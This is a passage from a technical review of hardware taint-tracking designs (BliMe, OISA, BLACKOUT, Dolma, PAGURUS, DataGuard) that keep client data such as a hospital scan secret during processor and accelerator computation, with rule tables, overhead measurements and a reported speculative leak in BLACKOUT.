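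Sharing tags therefore requires the hospital to trust an operating system, which BliMe was designed to avoid. The hospital would use remote attestation to check that the server runs a well-known, certified operating system. Asokan describes this operating system as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the rules but may read any data it can access. It has less to do than the operating system in a confidential virtual machine, because the processor still blocks side channels and the operating system only has to keep clients apart. GIFT, the monitor from Shi and colleagues, was designed from the start to rely on trusted software to separate users.

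In the one-bit version, all clients share the same tag, so the separation between clients depends entirely on the operating system.

### What was built and what was assumed

ElAtali's group built the taint-tracking processor by modifying BOOM, an open-source processor core. They added two instructions, *blnd* and *rblnd*, to import and export data, and an encryption engine that runs ChaCha20 with a delay of 19 clock cycles. The engine connects through BOOM's accelerator interface, so programmers can use it from C without changing the compiler.

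The security module was not built. ElAtali argues that similar components already exist, such as Google's Titan M chip and Apple's Secure Enclave, and that the company assembling the server could embed a shared key in the module and the engine. That is a fair reason to think the module is feasible. But the client's trust in the server rests on the handshake, the attestation and the delivery of the session key, which exist only as a design. The Dolma experiments measured image classification and did not test the accelerator's attestation either.

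The sources also describe the prototype's instructions differently. Asokan's slides list instructions that mark memory as tainted or untainted, without mentioning encryption. Taken literally, these would include an instruction that untaints data without encrypting it, which the design rules out. The thesis describes instructions that always encrypt or decrypt as they change the tag, so the slides may be abbreviated. A finished chip would have to work the way the thesis describes.

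## The rules a processor enforces on tainted data

Once the hospital's scan is in memory with its taint tag, the provider's program starts to compute on it. For every instruction that uses a tainted value, the processor either executes the instruction and taints the result, or raises a fault. BliMe has a short set of rules for choosing between the two. An earlier design, OISA, makes similar checks but lets the program decide when data is no longer secret.

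### Safe and unsafe operands in OISA

An instruction set specifies what each processor instruction computes, but usually not how long the instruction takes or what traces it leaves in the cache. Programmers who write data-oblivious code therefore have to assume that certain instructions are safe for secrets. Yu, Hsiung and colleagues (2019), in *Data Oblivious ISA Extensions for Side Channel-Resistant and High Performance Computing*, list eleven ways a processor could undermine that assumption. For example, programmers use the conditional move instruction to pick one of two values without a branch, but a manufacturer could implement it with a hidden branch in its next chip. Code that was safe on the old chip would then leak secrets on the new one.

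OISA adds a second set of instructions to the instruction set and labels each operand, or input to an instruction, as safe or unsafe. A safe operand can take secret data, and the chip's designers must ensure that nothing an attacker can observe depends on its value. An unsafe operand can take only public data. For example, both inputs to OISA's addition instruction are safe, but the inputs to its branch instruction and the address in its ordinary load instruction are unsafe.

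Every word of data has a one-bit tag, secret or public, and the processor checks the tags before each instruction executes. Public data can go into any operand. When secret data is in a safe operand, the processor keeps the instruction's timing and errors from revealing it. For example, integer division on the prototype takes between 6 and 66 clock cycles depending on the numbers, so the processor makes every division of secret numbers take 66. If a secret value would cause an error, such as division by zero, the processor uses a fixed result and continues, because stopping would reveal that the value was zero. When secret data is in an unsafe operand, the processor blocks the instruction. It also ends the program, unless the instruction was speculative, meaning the processor had started on it before knowing whether the program needed it.

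OISA has special loads and stores that accept a secret address. They work only on a reserved part of the cache, 32 KB in the experiments, which ordinary loads cannot reach. A program can read a secret position in a small table there with one access, instead of reading every entry. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, a range of data-oblivious programs ran faster with OISA than data-oblivious code on ordinary machines, at 8.8 times the speed on small inputs and 1.7 times on large ones. The extra circuitry increased the area of a BOOM processor core by 4.25%.

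A program taints its own data with the instruction *oseal* and untaints it with *ounseal*. The processor delays *ounseal* until every earlier instruction has finished, so incorrect speculation can't release a secret early. But it executes *ounseal* for any program. Yu and colleagues assume the program uses the instructions correctly, which is reasonable for a cryptographic library whose author wants to protect the key, but not for code the hospital distrusts.

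### What an attacker can see

BliMe lets software untaint data only by encrypting it, so its rules have to hold even if the program tries to break them. ElAtali divides everything stored in the processor and memory into two kinds of state. Taggable state has a taint tag and can hold secrets. It consists of the values in registers, caches and main memory, and on the buses and queues that carry values between them. Visible state has no tag, so no secret may influence it. It includes the addresses of cached data, the records the processor uses to predict branches, the performance counters, and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.

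The most important rule keeps secrets out of the program counter, which has no tag. A branch changes the program counter, so a branch on a secret would put information about the secret there. The rule therefore forbids every branch that depends on a secret.

ElAtali then lists the observable outputs, which an attacker in control of the server's software could watch:

- all visible state
- any taggable state whose tag is zero
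- the addresses of requests to main memory
- the running time of an instruction or a sequence of instructions
- faults

The list does not include physical signals such as voltage. The tags aren't secret, so software can safely check whether a value is tainted. A hostile operating system can therefore determine where the hospital's scan is in memory and how large it is, but not what it shows.

### The rule table

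A result that depends on a tainted input gets that input's tag. An instruction faults if it would let a tainted value influence an observable output, or if it combines data from two clients. In the table, *a* and *b* are the tags of two different clients.

| Instruction | Inputs | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or logic | Running time depends on the value of a tainted input | Fault |
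| Arithmetic or logic | Both public | Result is public |
| Arithmetic or logic | One with tag *a*, one public | Result gets tag *a* |
| Arithmetic or logic | Both with tag *a* | Result gets tag *a* |
| Arithmetic or logic | One with tag *a*, one with tag *b* | Fault |
| Branch | Public target address, public condition | Branch goes ahead |
| Branch | Tainted target address | Fault |
| Branch | Tainted condition | Fault |
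| Load | Public address, public data | Register is public |
| Load | Public address, data with tag *a* | Register gets tag *a* |
| Load | Tainted address | Fault |
| Store | Public address, public data | Memory is public |
| Store | Public address, data with tag *a* | Memory gets tag *a* |
| Store | Tainted address | Fault |

Suppose one pixel of the scan has the value 180 and the hospital's tag, 7. The provider's program adds a public weight of 5 to it. Addition takes the same time whatever the numbers are, so the processor performs it and tags the result, 185, with 7. Anyone who knew the result and the weight could work out the pixel, so the result has to be as secret as the pixel.

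Suppose the program uses the pixel to look up an entry in a brightness-correction table that starts at address 1000. The processor lets it add the pixel's value, 180, to 1000 and gives the sum, 1180, tag 7. The processor faults on the next instruction, which tries to load from address 1180. That load would bring part of the table into the cache, and another program sharing the cache could find out roughly which part and so estimate the pixel's brightness.

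A branch fails in a similar way. If the program tests whether the pixel is brighter than 128, the comparison gives a 1 with tag 7. The processor allows the comparison but blocks the branch that depends on it, because the program's running time could reveal which way the branch went.

The fault doesn't reveal the pixel's value, because the processor decides whether to fault from the tags and the type of instruction. A pixel of 20 would have caused the same fault at the same point. According to ElAtali, an observer who times a program on BliMe learns only what they would learn by timing it on an array of zeroes of the same length.

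Finally, suppose the program tries to average the hospital's pixel with a pixel from another client, whose tag is 12. The processor raises a fault because the average would depend on both clients' data, and either client could learn something about the other's image by decrypting it. The eight-bit version of BliMe has only one tag for each block of eight bytes, so the processor also raises a fault if a program writes a single byte with tag 7 into a block with tag 12.

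### Harder cases

OISA slows a division on secret data to its longest possible time, whereas BliMe blocks any tainted division whose running time depends on the numbers being divided. BliMe also prevents a tainted value from determining whether an error such as division by zero occurs. ElAtali and colleagues suggest that future versions could instead suppress the error, continue, and record in a tainted bit that the answer is invalid. The program would return that bit to the client with the encrypted results, so only the client would learn about the error.

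The basic arithmetic rule sometimes taints a result that contains no secret. For example, the exclusive-or of a register with itself is always zero, so the processor can safely mark the result as public. The group's formal model of BliMe includes this exception and a few others, such as multiplying by a public zero. If a weight in the classifier is zero, its product with any pixel is also zero, and marking that product as public reveals only the weight, which was already public. Tiwari and colleagues used the same reasoning for AND gates in gate-level tracking.

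A processor can't always recognise when a result computed from tainted data is safe to reveal. For instance, authenticated encryption ends with a check for tampering, and its outcome stays tainted even when it is safe to reveal. A program on BliMe can't branch on that outcome, so it has to continue as though the check had succeeded and let the client read the outcome at the end.

The rules don't limit what a program can compute in principle. ElAtali and colleagues argue this by comparing BliMe with the Z3, an early computer designed by Konrad Zuse. The Z3 had no conditional branches and could not compute the address of the data it wanted, but it could simulate any Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) with a finite tape. BliMe allows everything the Z3 could do, as well as branches and addresses that depend on public data. Programs written in the usual way can still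 break the rules, so a provider may have to rewrite some of its inference code.

### Adding tags to a real processor

ElAtali's group implemented these rules in BOOM, an out-of-order processor core that starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready rather than strictly in program order. The core handles many values at once, and each one has to keep its tag.

BOOM is written in Chisel, a programming language for describing circuits. The group defined a new Chisel data type that packages a value with its tag. The compiler checks types strictly, so it rejects any part of the design that uses the value alone, unless that part was written specifically to handle the new type. These rejections also showed the group every place in the design where secret data could go. The method is good at catching a forgotten tag, but it can't catch a circuit that handles the tag and applies the wrong rule.

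Each register and each block of data in the two levels of data cache has a tag. When a program needs data that isn't in the second-level cache, the cache sends main memory separate requests for the data and its tags. The instruction cache has no tags, because a processor should never execute secret data as instructions. If a tainted value arrives there, the hardware replaces it with zero and marks it as invalid. The arithmetic units pass tags on to their results, and the unit that calculates memory addresses raises a fault if any of its inputs is tainted.

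Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical addresses by looking them up in page tables that the operating system keeps in memory. BliMe's threat model includes a hostile operating system, so these tables might contain secret data. The hardware that reads the tables therefore replaces any tainted entry with zero before using it. Otherwise a secret could determine which physical address a program reads, even though the virtual address was public.

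### Speculative execution

In speculative execution, a modern processor predicts which way a branch will go, runs ahead, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded instructions can still leave traces in the cache, which Spectre attacks exploit. An attacker influences the predictions so that the processor briefly runs instructions the program would never have run, and then recovers a secret from the traces.

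Careful programming alone can't prevent this, and it can happen without an attacker. Yu and colleagues give the example of a data-oblivious program that decrypts a message in a loop. If the processor predicts that the loop has ended a few rounds early, it departs from the program's intended sequence of instructions and may pass half-decrypted data to code that treats its input as public.

Both OISA and BliMe apply their rules to every instruction, including those the processor runs speculatively. Tainted values keep their tags during speculation, and a load with a tainted address never reaches the cache. Predictions must also be independent of secrets. BliMe can leave its predictor on because tainted data never reaches the prediction circuits. When a branch fails because its condition is tainted, those circuits aren't updated with the direction it would have taken.

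An earlier defence, Speculative Taint Tracking, works similarly but removes the taint once the processor has confirmed its guess. That is enough to stop secrets leaking through wrong guesses, but the program can then use the data without restriction. BliMe keeps the taint, so the same rules apply after speculation ends.

Data-oblivious code on BOOM speculates normally and loses no time to these checks. This is partly because BOOM is a fairly simple design that bases its predictions only on the outcomes of branches and similar operations. Some processors also use the contents of memory to predict which data a program will need next. ElAtali notes that a version of BliMe for such a processor would have to disable this feature for tainted data, which could slow programs somewhat.

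OISA has stronger evidence on speculation than BliMe in one respect. Yu and colleagues proved that secrets don't affect what an attacker sees on an abstract processor that speculates and runs instructions out of order, provided the program doesn't use *ounseal*. They describe their argument that the real BOOM matches the abstract processor as best effort. BliMe's machine-checked proof doesn't cover speculation because it uses a simpler processor that completes one instruction at a time. BliMe's security against speculative attacks therefore depends on the design argument and on how carefully its developers modified BOOM.

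### What the tags cost

The group measured BliMe's overhead for a paper published in 2024, and ElAtali repeated the results in the 2025 thesis. They ran the processor on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip used to test designs before manufacturing. To measure speed, they ran ten programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of tests that includes a compiler and a video encoder.

| Change from unmodified BOOM | One-bit tags | Eight-bit tags |
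|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown | 23% | 23% |
| Estimated power | +0.9% | +1.4% |
| Logic (lookup tables on the FPGA) | +4.0% | +9.0% |
| Registers on the FPGA | +3.9% | +9.0% |

The modified processor could run at the same clock speed as the original, so the slowdown comes from extra clock cycles. Most of these are spent fetching tags from main memory. The cause is that the Chipyard toolkit reads memory in blocks of eight words, which also explains the extra memory that the eight-bit version used. When the processor needs only a few tags, the memory bus is busy for seven extra cycles carrying unneeded words.

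Fixing this would have required extensive changes to Chipyard, so the group simulated the fix in gem5, a program that models a processor in software. They first simulated the design as built, and its average slowdown was 25%, close to the 23% on the FPGA. When they reduced each tag request to an eighth of the size of its data request, the slowdown fell to 8%.

ElAtali and colleagues argue that 8% is the fairer figure for a commercial chip. The larger figure comes from a limitation of the toolkit, not of BliMe, and a manufacturer designing its own memory system would have no reason to copy that limitation. The smaller requests don't weaken security. The researchers add that a small cache just for tags would reduce the overhead further.

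The 8% overhead seems right as an estimate of what BliMe could achieve, but nobody has measured it on hardware. The simulator's 25% for BliMe as built is close to the 23% measured on the FPGA, which suggests that it models the main source of overhead correctly. Because gem5 is slow, each simulated run skipped the first ten billion instructions and covered only the next one billion, whereas the FPGA ran the programs in full.

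Neither figure includes the slowdown from making software follow the rules. SPEC programs frequently branch on their data, so they could not have run with tainted inputs. The tests therefore measure how much the tags slow down software that handles no secrets. A classifier working on the hospital's scan would slow down further wherever its programmers had to replace branches and table lookups with data-oblivious code.

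For comparison, ElAtali cites an overhead of about 35% for OISA's fastest tests, matrix multiplication and a neural network, on inputs too large for the cache. Both tests are closer to inference than most of SPEC. But OISA was tested with different programs on a different simulated machine than BliMe, so the figure doesn't show that BliMe would be faster on the same job.

### BLACKOUT: putting the mark on the pointer

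BliMe stores a tag beside the data. BLACKOUT, which ElAtali's group published with researchers at Ericsson in 2025, instead marks the pointer that a program uses to reach the data. It extends CHERI, in which a program can't forge a pointer, called a capability, or widen its memory limits. BLACKOUT uses a spare bit in each capability to show whether it leads to secret data.

When a program loads a value through a marked pointer, the processor taints the register that receives it. Under rules like BliMe's, the taint then spreads to results computed from that value, and the processor raises a fault if the program uses a tainted value as an address or to decide a branch. To write a tainted value back to memory, the program normally has to use another marked pointer.

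This scheme suits a program whose author wants to protect secrets but might make mistakes, not one that the hospital distrusts. It relies on a modified compiler to produce code that uses the marked pointers correctly.

ElAtali reports that programs ran 1.5% slower on average with BLACKOUT than on the CHERI processor it extends, and 23.5% slower than on an unprotected baseline. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from CHERI rather than taint tracking. The surrounding software can also affect overhead substantially. In their conference slides for *BLACKOUT*, ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues report an overhead of 52.1% for a binary search, which fell to 9.1% when the program ran directly on the hardware without an operating system.

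### A leak through the stack pointer

According to the same slides, BLACKOUT "successfully stops all Spectre attacks" in the group's tests. The group released its software openly in October 2025 as *BLACKOUT* (2025). In September 2026, *SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) showed that speculative execution could still leak secrets from the BLACKOUT prototype.

The weakness concerns the stack, the memory where a program keeps its local variables and saves the contents of registers. BLACKOUT is meant to prevent marked and unmarked pointers from covering the same memory, but it makes an exception for the stack because programs keep secret and public values there side by side. The pointer to the whole stack is therefore unmarked, even though some of the data it covers is secret. This is harmless in normal operation because the compiler produces code that reaches each secret variable only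 through its own marked pointer.

During speculation, however, the processor may run instructions in an order that the compiler never intended. Song and colleagues found that it could load a secret through the unmarked stack pointer. The secret entered a register untainted, so the processor didn't stop it from leaving a trace in the cache. They demonstrated two such attacks on the prototype, one exposing secret local variables and the other exposing secrets that a program had temporarily saved from registers. The attacker had to run code on the same processor and influence its predictions, but didn't need physical access. Song and colleagues expect related weaknesses to be exploitable too, although one would need a form of speculation that the prototype lacks.

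Song and colleagues propose an alternative, SCHERI, that reverses BLACKOUT's treatment of the stack. The stack pointer is always marked as secret, and the hardware puts a special label on public values instead. If a label is lost, the processor treats a public value as secret, which may slow the program down but reveals nothing. They prove, for a mathematical model, that a program that doesn't leak secrets in normal execution won't leak them through speculation either. They did not build the processor or measure its speed.

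SCHERI also has a narrower aim than BLACKOUT. BLACKOUT raises a fault when a program tries to branch on a secret, even during non-speculative execution. SCHERI's rules only prevent speculation from adding new leaks, so a carelessly written program could still leak its secrets. The BLACKOUT team does not appear to have published a reply.

The flaw Song and colleagues found arises because one pointer can mark data as secret while another pointer to the same data does not. They did not examine BliMe. BliMe tags the memory location itself, so a program that reads the hospital's scan gets a tainted value whichever pointer it uses.

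## Taint tracking inside a matrix-multiplication accelerator

BliMe controls what a processor can do with the hospital's scan, but an ordinary processor is too slow for most neural networks. Most of the work in an image classifier is matrix multiplication, which servers usually pass to an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for that job. In *Gemmini*, Genc, Kim and colleagues (2019) simulated one such accelerator at 1 GHz. It classified 22.8 images per second with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 1,130 times as fast as the BOOM core on which BliMe is built. At that ratio, BOOM alone would need about 50 seconds per image.

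### Why the accelerator needs tags too

An accelerator reads and writes main memory directly (direct memory access), so the processor's instruction checks don't apply to those accesses. An accelerator that ignored taint tags would read the hospital's tainted scan and write back an untainted result. The processor would then treat the result as public, and the provider's program could send it anywhere.

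*PAGURUS* (Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and Carloni, 2018) gives the example of a surveillance program that holds a secret image of a face. If the program converts the image to greyscale in software, the processor tags the result. If an accelerator without tags does the conversion, the grey image comes back untagged and can leak.

They also demonstrated the problem on a small open-source chip whose processor they had extended with taint tracking, which tagged outside input as suspicious. The test program averaged numbers and had a memory bug that let an attacker who supplied its input overwrite a pointer. When the averaging ran in software, the processor raised an exception as soon as the program tried to use the tainted pointer. When an ordinary accelerator did the averaging, the tags disappeared and the attack succeeded. With an accelerator that passed the tags on, the processor stopped the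 attack again.

ElAtali and colleagues built Dolma to close this gap for BliMe by adding taint tracking to Gemmini, the accelerator from Genc and colleagues. Secure accelerators more often encrypt memory and use hashes to detect changes, as *SeDA* (2025) explains. These protections don't stop a program that is allowed to use the data from leaking it.

### How Gemmini multiplies matrices

Gemmini generates accelerators with the size and features that designers choose. Genc and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and MIT, report working chips in two manufacturing processes. *MESC* (2024), a scheduling paper, calls Gemmini's design representative of neural-network accelerators in general, so a method that works on it has a fair chance of working on other accelerators.

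Gemmini is built around a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add a third in every clock cycle. The array reads its inputs from scratchpads, on-chip memory that software fills and empties explicitly. A separate memory collects the results at higher precision. In a version with a 16×16 array, these memories took up 67.1% of the area and the array 11.3%. The processor sends Gemmini commands such as "load this data" or "start multiplying", and Gemmini fetches the data from main memory by itself.

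The array computes

C = A·B + D

For inference, *B* usually holds the model's weights. Each row of *A* holds input from one image, and the matching row of *D* holds numbers to add, such as running totals from an earlier step. Gemmini can keep *B* in place while rows of *A* and *D* stream through, one straight after another. This suits a server that applies the same model to many images, because it loads the weights once and then feeds in inputs without a pause. (Gemmini can also keep *D* in place and stream *A* and *B*.)

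Suppose a 2×2 array holds public weights with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1). Client 5 sends the input row (2, 3), with (1, 0) to add. The result is

c₁ = 2·1 + 3·2 + 1 = 9

c₂ = 2·4 + 3·1 + 0 = 11

Client 9's row follows immediately. Its input is (1, 0), with (0, 2) to add, and its result is (1, 6).

The array spreads this work over several steps. Each unit holds one weight. It multiplies the weight by an input number arriving from the left and adds the running total from above. It then passes the new total down and the input number to the right. The table shows both rows passing through, with the owner of each calculation in brackets.

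| Step | Top left, weight 1 | Top right, weight 4 | Bottom left, weight 2 | Bottom right, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·1 + 1 = 3 (client 5) | | | |
| 2 | 1·1 + 0 = 1 (client 9) | 2·4 + 0 = 8 (client 5) | 3·2 + 3 = 9 (client 5) | |
| 3 | | 1·4 + 2 = 6 (client 9) | 0·2 + 1 = 1 (client 9) | 3·1 + 8 = 11 (client 5) |
| 4 | | | | 0·1 + 6 = 6 (client 9) |

At step 2, three units are busy, one with client 9's data and two with client 5's. The array holds both clients' numbers at the same time but never combines them, because each running total moves down the grid in step with its own row. Extra registers at the edges delay some numbers so that the right ones arrive at each unit together and each finished row reaches the scratchpad all at once.

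### One tag per row

A matrix-multiplication array always moves data in the same pattern, whatever the numbers are, so the hardware can work out a result's tag before the data enters the array. The most direct method, adding tracking logic to every unit, would also work, but ElAtali and colleagues consider it needlessly large, and gate-level tracking larger still.

Dolma gives each row one tag. The tag of an output row depends on the matching rows of *A* and *D* and on all the rows of *B*, because every weight contributes to the output row. If all these input rows are public, the output row is public. If some have non-zero tags and those tags are all the same, the output row gets that tag. If two have different non-zero tags, the operation faults and produces no further output.

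| Tag of *A*'s row | Tag of *D*'s row | Tag of *B* | Output row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Public |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Tag 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | Tag 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Tag 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | Fault |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | Fault |

The circuit first checks for a clash and then combines the tags with a bitwise OR, which gives 1 wherever at least one input has a 1. Once the check has passed, all the non-zero tags are equal, so the OR returns that same tag. Without this check first, a result that mixed data from clients 5 (0101 in binary) and 9 (1001) would carry the tag 13 (1101), which belongs to a third client.

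Dolma then puts the tag into a queue that runs alongside the array. Every row takes the same number of clock cycles to pass through the array, and the queue has the same delay. In the example, tag 5 enters the queue as client 5's row enters the array and comes out when (9, 11) is ready for the scratchpad. Tag 9 follows one step behind and comes out with (1, 6). The arithmetic units need no changes.

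For a 2×2 array, this design needs three tag registers instead of four. It saves more on the logic that calculates tags, because three small circuits replace the one in every unit. The saving grows with the square of the array's width, since an 8×8 array has 64 units and a 32×32 array has 1,024, but either can use a single queue.

The rule also applies when the weights are a client's data. Suppose client 5 uploads a private model, so *B* has tag 5, and the server's software tries to multiply client 9's row (1, 0) by *B*. The product would be (1, 4), the first row of client 5's weights. Giving it tag 9 would reveal those weights to client 9, and giving it tag 5 would reveal client 9's input to client 5. Dolma compares the tags before the row enters the array and raises a fault.

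Row-level tags are less precise than tags on individual numbers. One tainted number taints its whole row, and any tainted row of *B* taints everything the array produces. Software also has to avoid putting two clients' data in the same row. These limits matter little for image classification, because the numbers in a row normally come from one image, and a tainted row gives a tainted result anyway.

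### Scratchpads and partial writes

The hospital's data must also keep its tag while it is in a scratchpad. The operating system controls context switches, in which one program stops using the accelerator and another starts. In BliMe's threat model, the operating system is hostile, so it could let the hospital's program load a scan into Gemmini and then switch to a program of its own. Dolma therefore stores a tag with every scratchpad row, so the data stays tainted and the same rules apply whichever program uses the row next.

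Other designs protect scratchpads by clearing or dividing them. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) found that a customer of a shared accelerator could read an earlier customer's leftover data from the scratchpad. Its design confines each customer to its own part of the memory and overwrites secret data with zeros once the program has finished with it. It also hides some things that Dolma doesn't, such as the pattern of memory traffic, from which an observer can work out the structure of a private model. Programs slowed by 3.96% to 34.87%, depending on which protections were on. Clients still have to trust the compiler, the software that translates the model into accelerator commands.

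Giving each scratchpad row a single tag creates a problem when a write covers only part of the row. Main memory has a tag for every 64 bits, but a scratchpad row can be wider than that and may take several writes to fill. If one write carries client 5's data and the next carries client 9's, a single tag can't describe the row. Dolma therefore has to compare the row's existing tag with the incoming one and reject the write if they conflict. ElAtali and colleagues use the same rule for partial writes in the BliMe processor.

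Checking a row's old tag before writing new data takes an extra clock cycle, because scratchpad memory needs a full cycle for each read or write. Keeping the tags in faster registers would avoid the delay, but a large scratchpad would need too many of them. Dolma instead spreads each write over two cycles, reading the row's current tag in the first, then checking for a clash and writing in the second. The next write can start while the previous one is in its second cycle, so a series of writes loses almost no time.

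Overlapping the writes creates another conflict, because a program might write to a row and try to read it in the next cycle, before the new data has arrived. The memory can't read and write the same address at once, so Dolma sends the new data straight to the reader, but only if the write passed its tag check.

### Commands and activation functions

Each command that a processor sends to Gemmini carries two values from the processor's registers. Some of these values are memory addresses, and others select an operation. If either kind were tainted, it would leak, because an observer could learn the address from the pattern of memory accesses or the operation from what Gemmini does next. Dolma raises a fault if a command or either of its values is tainted.

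Gemmini also keeps a small store of recent address translations. If a tainted translation arrives, Dolma replaces it with zero, as BliMe does, and raises a fault.

To find every place that needed a change, the group relied on compiler errors, as it had in BOOM.

Gemmini also removes one of the main obstacles to running the hospital's classifier. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies an activation function such as ReLU. Software often implements this with a branch, and BliMe blocks branches on tainted data. Gemmini instead computes ReLU in a dedicated circuit of combinational logic, which has no sequence of steps that could vary with the data, so it takes the same time for every number. Dolma can copy the tag from input to output without adding clock cycles.

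Gemmini's control flow does not depend on the data it processes, so the only violation that data can cause is a conflict between tags. An accelerator that skipped multiplications by zero to save time would need further protection, because its running time would depend on the secret data.

### What the tests measured

The group published its measurements of Dolma in 2024, and ElAtali repeated them in the 2025 thesis. The group ran Linux on an FPGA design with one BOOM core and Gemmini, and used ResNet-50 to classify 100 random ImageNet images. The baseline was an unmodified Gemmini with an ordinary BOOM processor, so the results include the overhead of both BliMe and Dolma.

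| Array | Multiply-and-add units | Slowdown | Power without tracking | Power with tracking | Increase in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 64 | 6.0% | 4.95 W | 5.70 W | 15.2% |
| 16×16 | 256 | 6.5% | 5.43 W | 6.09 W | 12.2% |
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 4.4% | 6.99 W | 8.15 W | 16.5% |

The average slowdown was 5.6%. ElAtali and colleagues attribute most of it to fetching tags from main memory, and note that it is close to the 8% overhead of BliMe alone. But the 8% came from simulation, and BliMe's slowdown on an FPGA was 23%. The two sets of tests used different programs, which may explain much of the gap. An accelerator spends much of its time multiplying numbers already in its scratchpads, and it can fetch tags for the next batch while it does so.

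The power results are less favourable because the increase from taint tracking does not shrink as the array grows, and it exceeds one watt at 32×32. These figures are estimates from the FPGA design software and may not match a manufactured chip's power use.

The tracking circuitry takes up proportionally less of the design as the array grows. At 32×32 the tracking used 16.7% more of the FPGA's resources, and the proportion was considerably higher for the smaller arrays. This is partly because of row-level tagging, which makes the added logic grow much more slowly than the array. But the scratchpads were also the same size in all three versions, so their tags added a fixed amount of circuitry, which is a smaller share of a larger design. The tests don't separate these two effects.

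All the versions ran at 50 MHz, the default for this toolkit and FPGA, which gives a clock cycle of 20 nanoseconds. The slowest signals arrived with 0.17 to 0.31 nanoseconds to spare in the versions with Dolma and 0.26 to 0.37 in those without it. ElAtali and colleagues reasonably conclude that the tag checks don't slow the clock in these designs. At 1 GHz, the speed at which Genc and colleagues reported their results, a cycle lasts one nanosecond, so the checks would have far less time to finish. A manufactured chip would use faster circuits than an FPGA, but nobody has built one with Dolma to find out whether the checks would fit within a cycle.

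The tests therefore show that row-level tracking works in a complete system and adds little run time for one image classifier on a small accelerator. They don't show how much tracking would slow inference in a commercial data centre, where arrays are larger and the memory system is very different.

### Wrapping an unmodified accelerator

Dolma requires access to the accelerator's design. Piccolboni and colleagues had already shown how to add tracking without that access. Their PAGURUS shell is a circuit that surrounds the accelerator and intercepts its memory requests, and the accelerator itself handles no tags.

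Before each run, the accelerator's driver writes the expected input tag and the output tag into the shell's registers. As the accelerator loads data, the shell checks the tags stored among the numbers and passes on only the numbers. If a tag is wrong, the shell stops the accelerator. When results come out, the shell inserts the output tag among them.

The shell used about 1,600 lookup tables and 1,400 registers on an FPGA, regardless of which accelerator it surrounded. An earlier method that puts tracking inside the accelerator reportedly adds up to 31% to its logic. The shell also works with designs bought from another company. However, because it treats the accelerator as a black box, it may mark results as tainted when a more detailed method would show that they aren't.

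Designers can choose how far apart to place the tags in memory. Fewer tags take less time to load, but if an attacker overwrites part of the input, the shell may not reach a damaged tag until the accelerator has produced some output. Piccolboni and colleagues call the proportion of output produced by then "information leakage". It was highest for greyscale conversion, where each output pixel depends on a single input pixel, and lowest for multiplying a matrix by its transpose, where the accelerator has to read the whole input before it can finish the first row of the result. For each accelerator, they found a spacing that reduced the leakage to zero. Information leakage in this sense measures how quickly the shell detects tampering, not whether a hostile program can read a secret.

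A later demonstration, *Securing Accelerators with Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (2019), used tags to protect privacy. Its example system monitored hospital patients for falls, under a policy that allowed it to output only non-sensitive data.

The PAGURUS shell would not protect the hospital's scan from a hostile provider, because it is designed for buggy but not malicious programs and relies on the driver to set the output tag correctly. In BliMe's threat model, the provider may control the driver. Dolma reads the tags from memory, where software can't alter them, and computes the output tags in hardware. It can also stream rows from several clients through the array in one run, whereas the PAGURUS prototype uses one tag value for all the input and one for all the output. Like the PAGURUS shell, Dolma leaves the arithmetic units unchanged.

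### DataGuard: controlling what leaves a training run

*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) uses tags in a systolic-array accelerator to protect data during training. For example, several hospitals might want to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy on its own machines and sends back only gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. Gradients can still reveal something about individual patients, so the training program is supposed to add random noise before sending them. But the program comes from another organisation, and the hospital can't easily check that it adds the noise correctly.

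The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what outsiders see. Let *X* and *X′* be two datasets that differ by one record, *M* the randomised computation, and *K* any set of possible results. Then

P(M(X) ∈ K) ≤ eᵋ · P(M(X′) ∈ K) + δ

The smaller *ε* and *δ* are, the less the result reveals about whether a given record was included.

To achieve this, the program first clips the gradient, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit *C*. Two clipped gradients can then differ by at most 2*C*, even if they point in opposite directions. The program adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation

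σ = 2C·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

A stricter privacy setting therefore needs more noise, and so does a larger clipping limit.

DataGuard makes the accelerator enforce these steps. A new instruction, *add-noise*, adds the noise and keeps a running total that the hardware can use to calculate the gradient's length. A second, *audit*, checks that the length stayed within the limit and counts the rounds of training. The hospital sets a privacy budget in advance, and each round uses up part of it. The training program can run any computation, but only data that has gone through these checks can leave the machine.

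DataGuard's tags have the opposite meaning to BliMe's. A zero means the data is sensitive, and any other value means the data contains noise and records the round in which the program added it. All output from the systolic array is sensitive by default, so the accelerator rarely has to fetch the tags of its inputs. One byte of tag covers 512 bytes of data, compared with eight bytes in Dolma, and the tags for an accelerator with 32 GB of memory take up 64 MB. Dolma can't save memory in the same way because it has to record which client owns each piece of data.

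In simulations of four accelerators with 128×128 arrays, DataGuard slowed training by an average of 0.09% to 0.20%, depending on the accelerator. A stricter version that clips each record's gradient separately slowed it by 0.31% to 0.55%. The additions increased chip area by about 0.01%. Sanjaya and colleagues found that most of the extra memory requests overlapped with matrix multiplication and so caused little delay. This supports the same explanation for Dolma's modest slowdown.

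These figures are much lower than Dolma's partly because DataGuard protects against fewer threats. The hospital owns the machine, so it trusts the operating system, the processor and a privileged program that decides whether data may leave. Only the training program may be hostile. DataGuard also doesn't track anything computed outside the accelerator. Its method would not suit the classifier, because a hospital that sends a scan for analysis needs an exact answer, and noise strong enough to hide the scan would tend to spoil the diagnosis.

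### Transformers

The published tests of Dolma didn't include a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Genc and colleagues ran BERT, an early transformer, on Gemmini 144 times faster than on a simple processor core, but without taint tracking.

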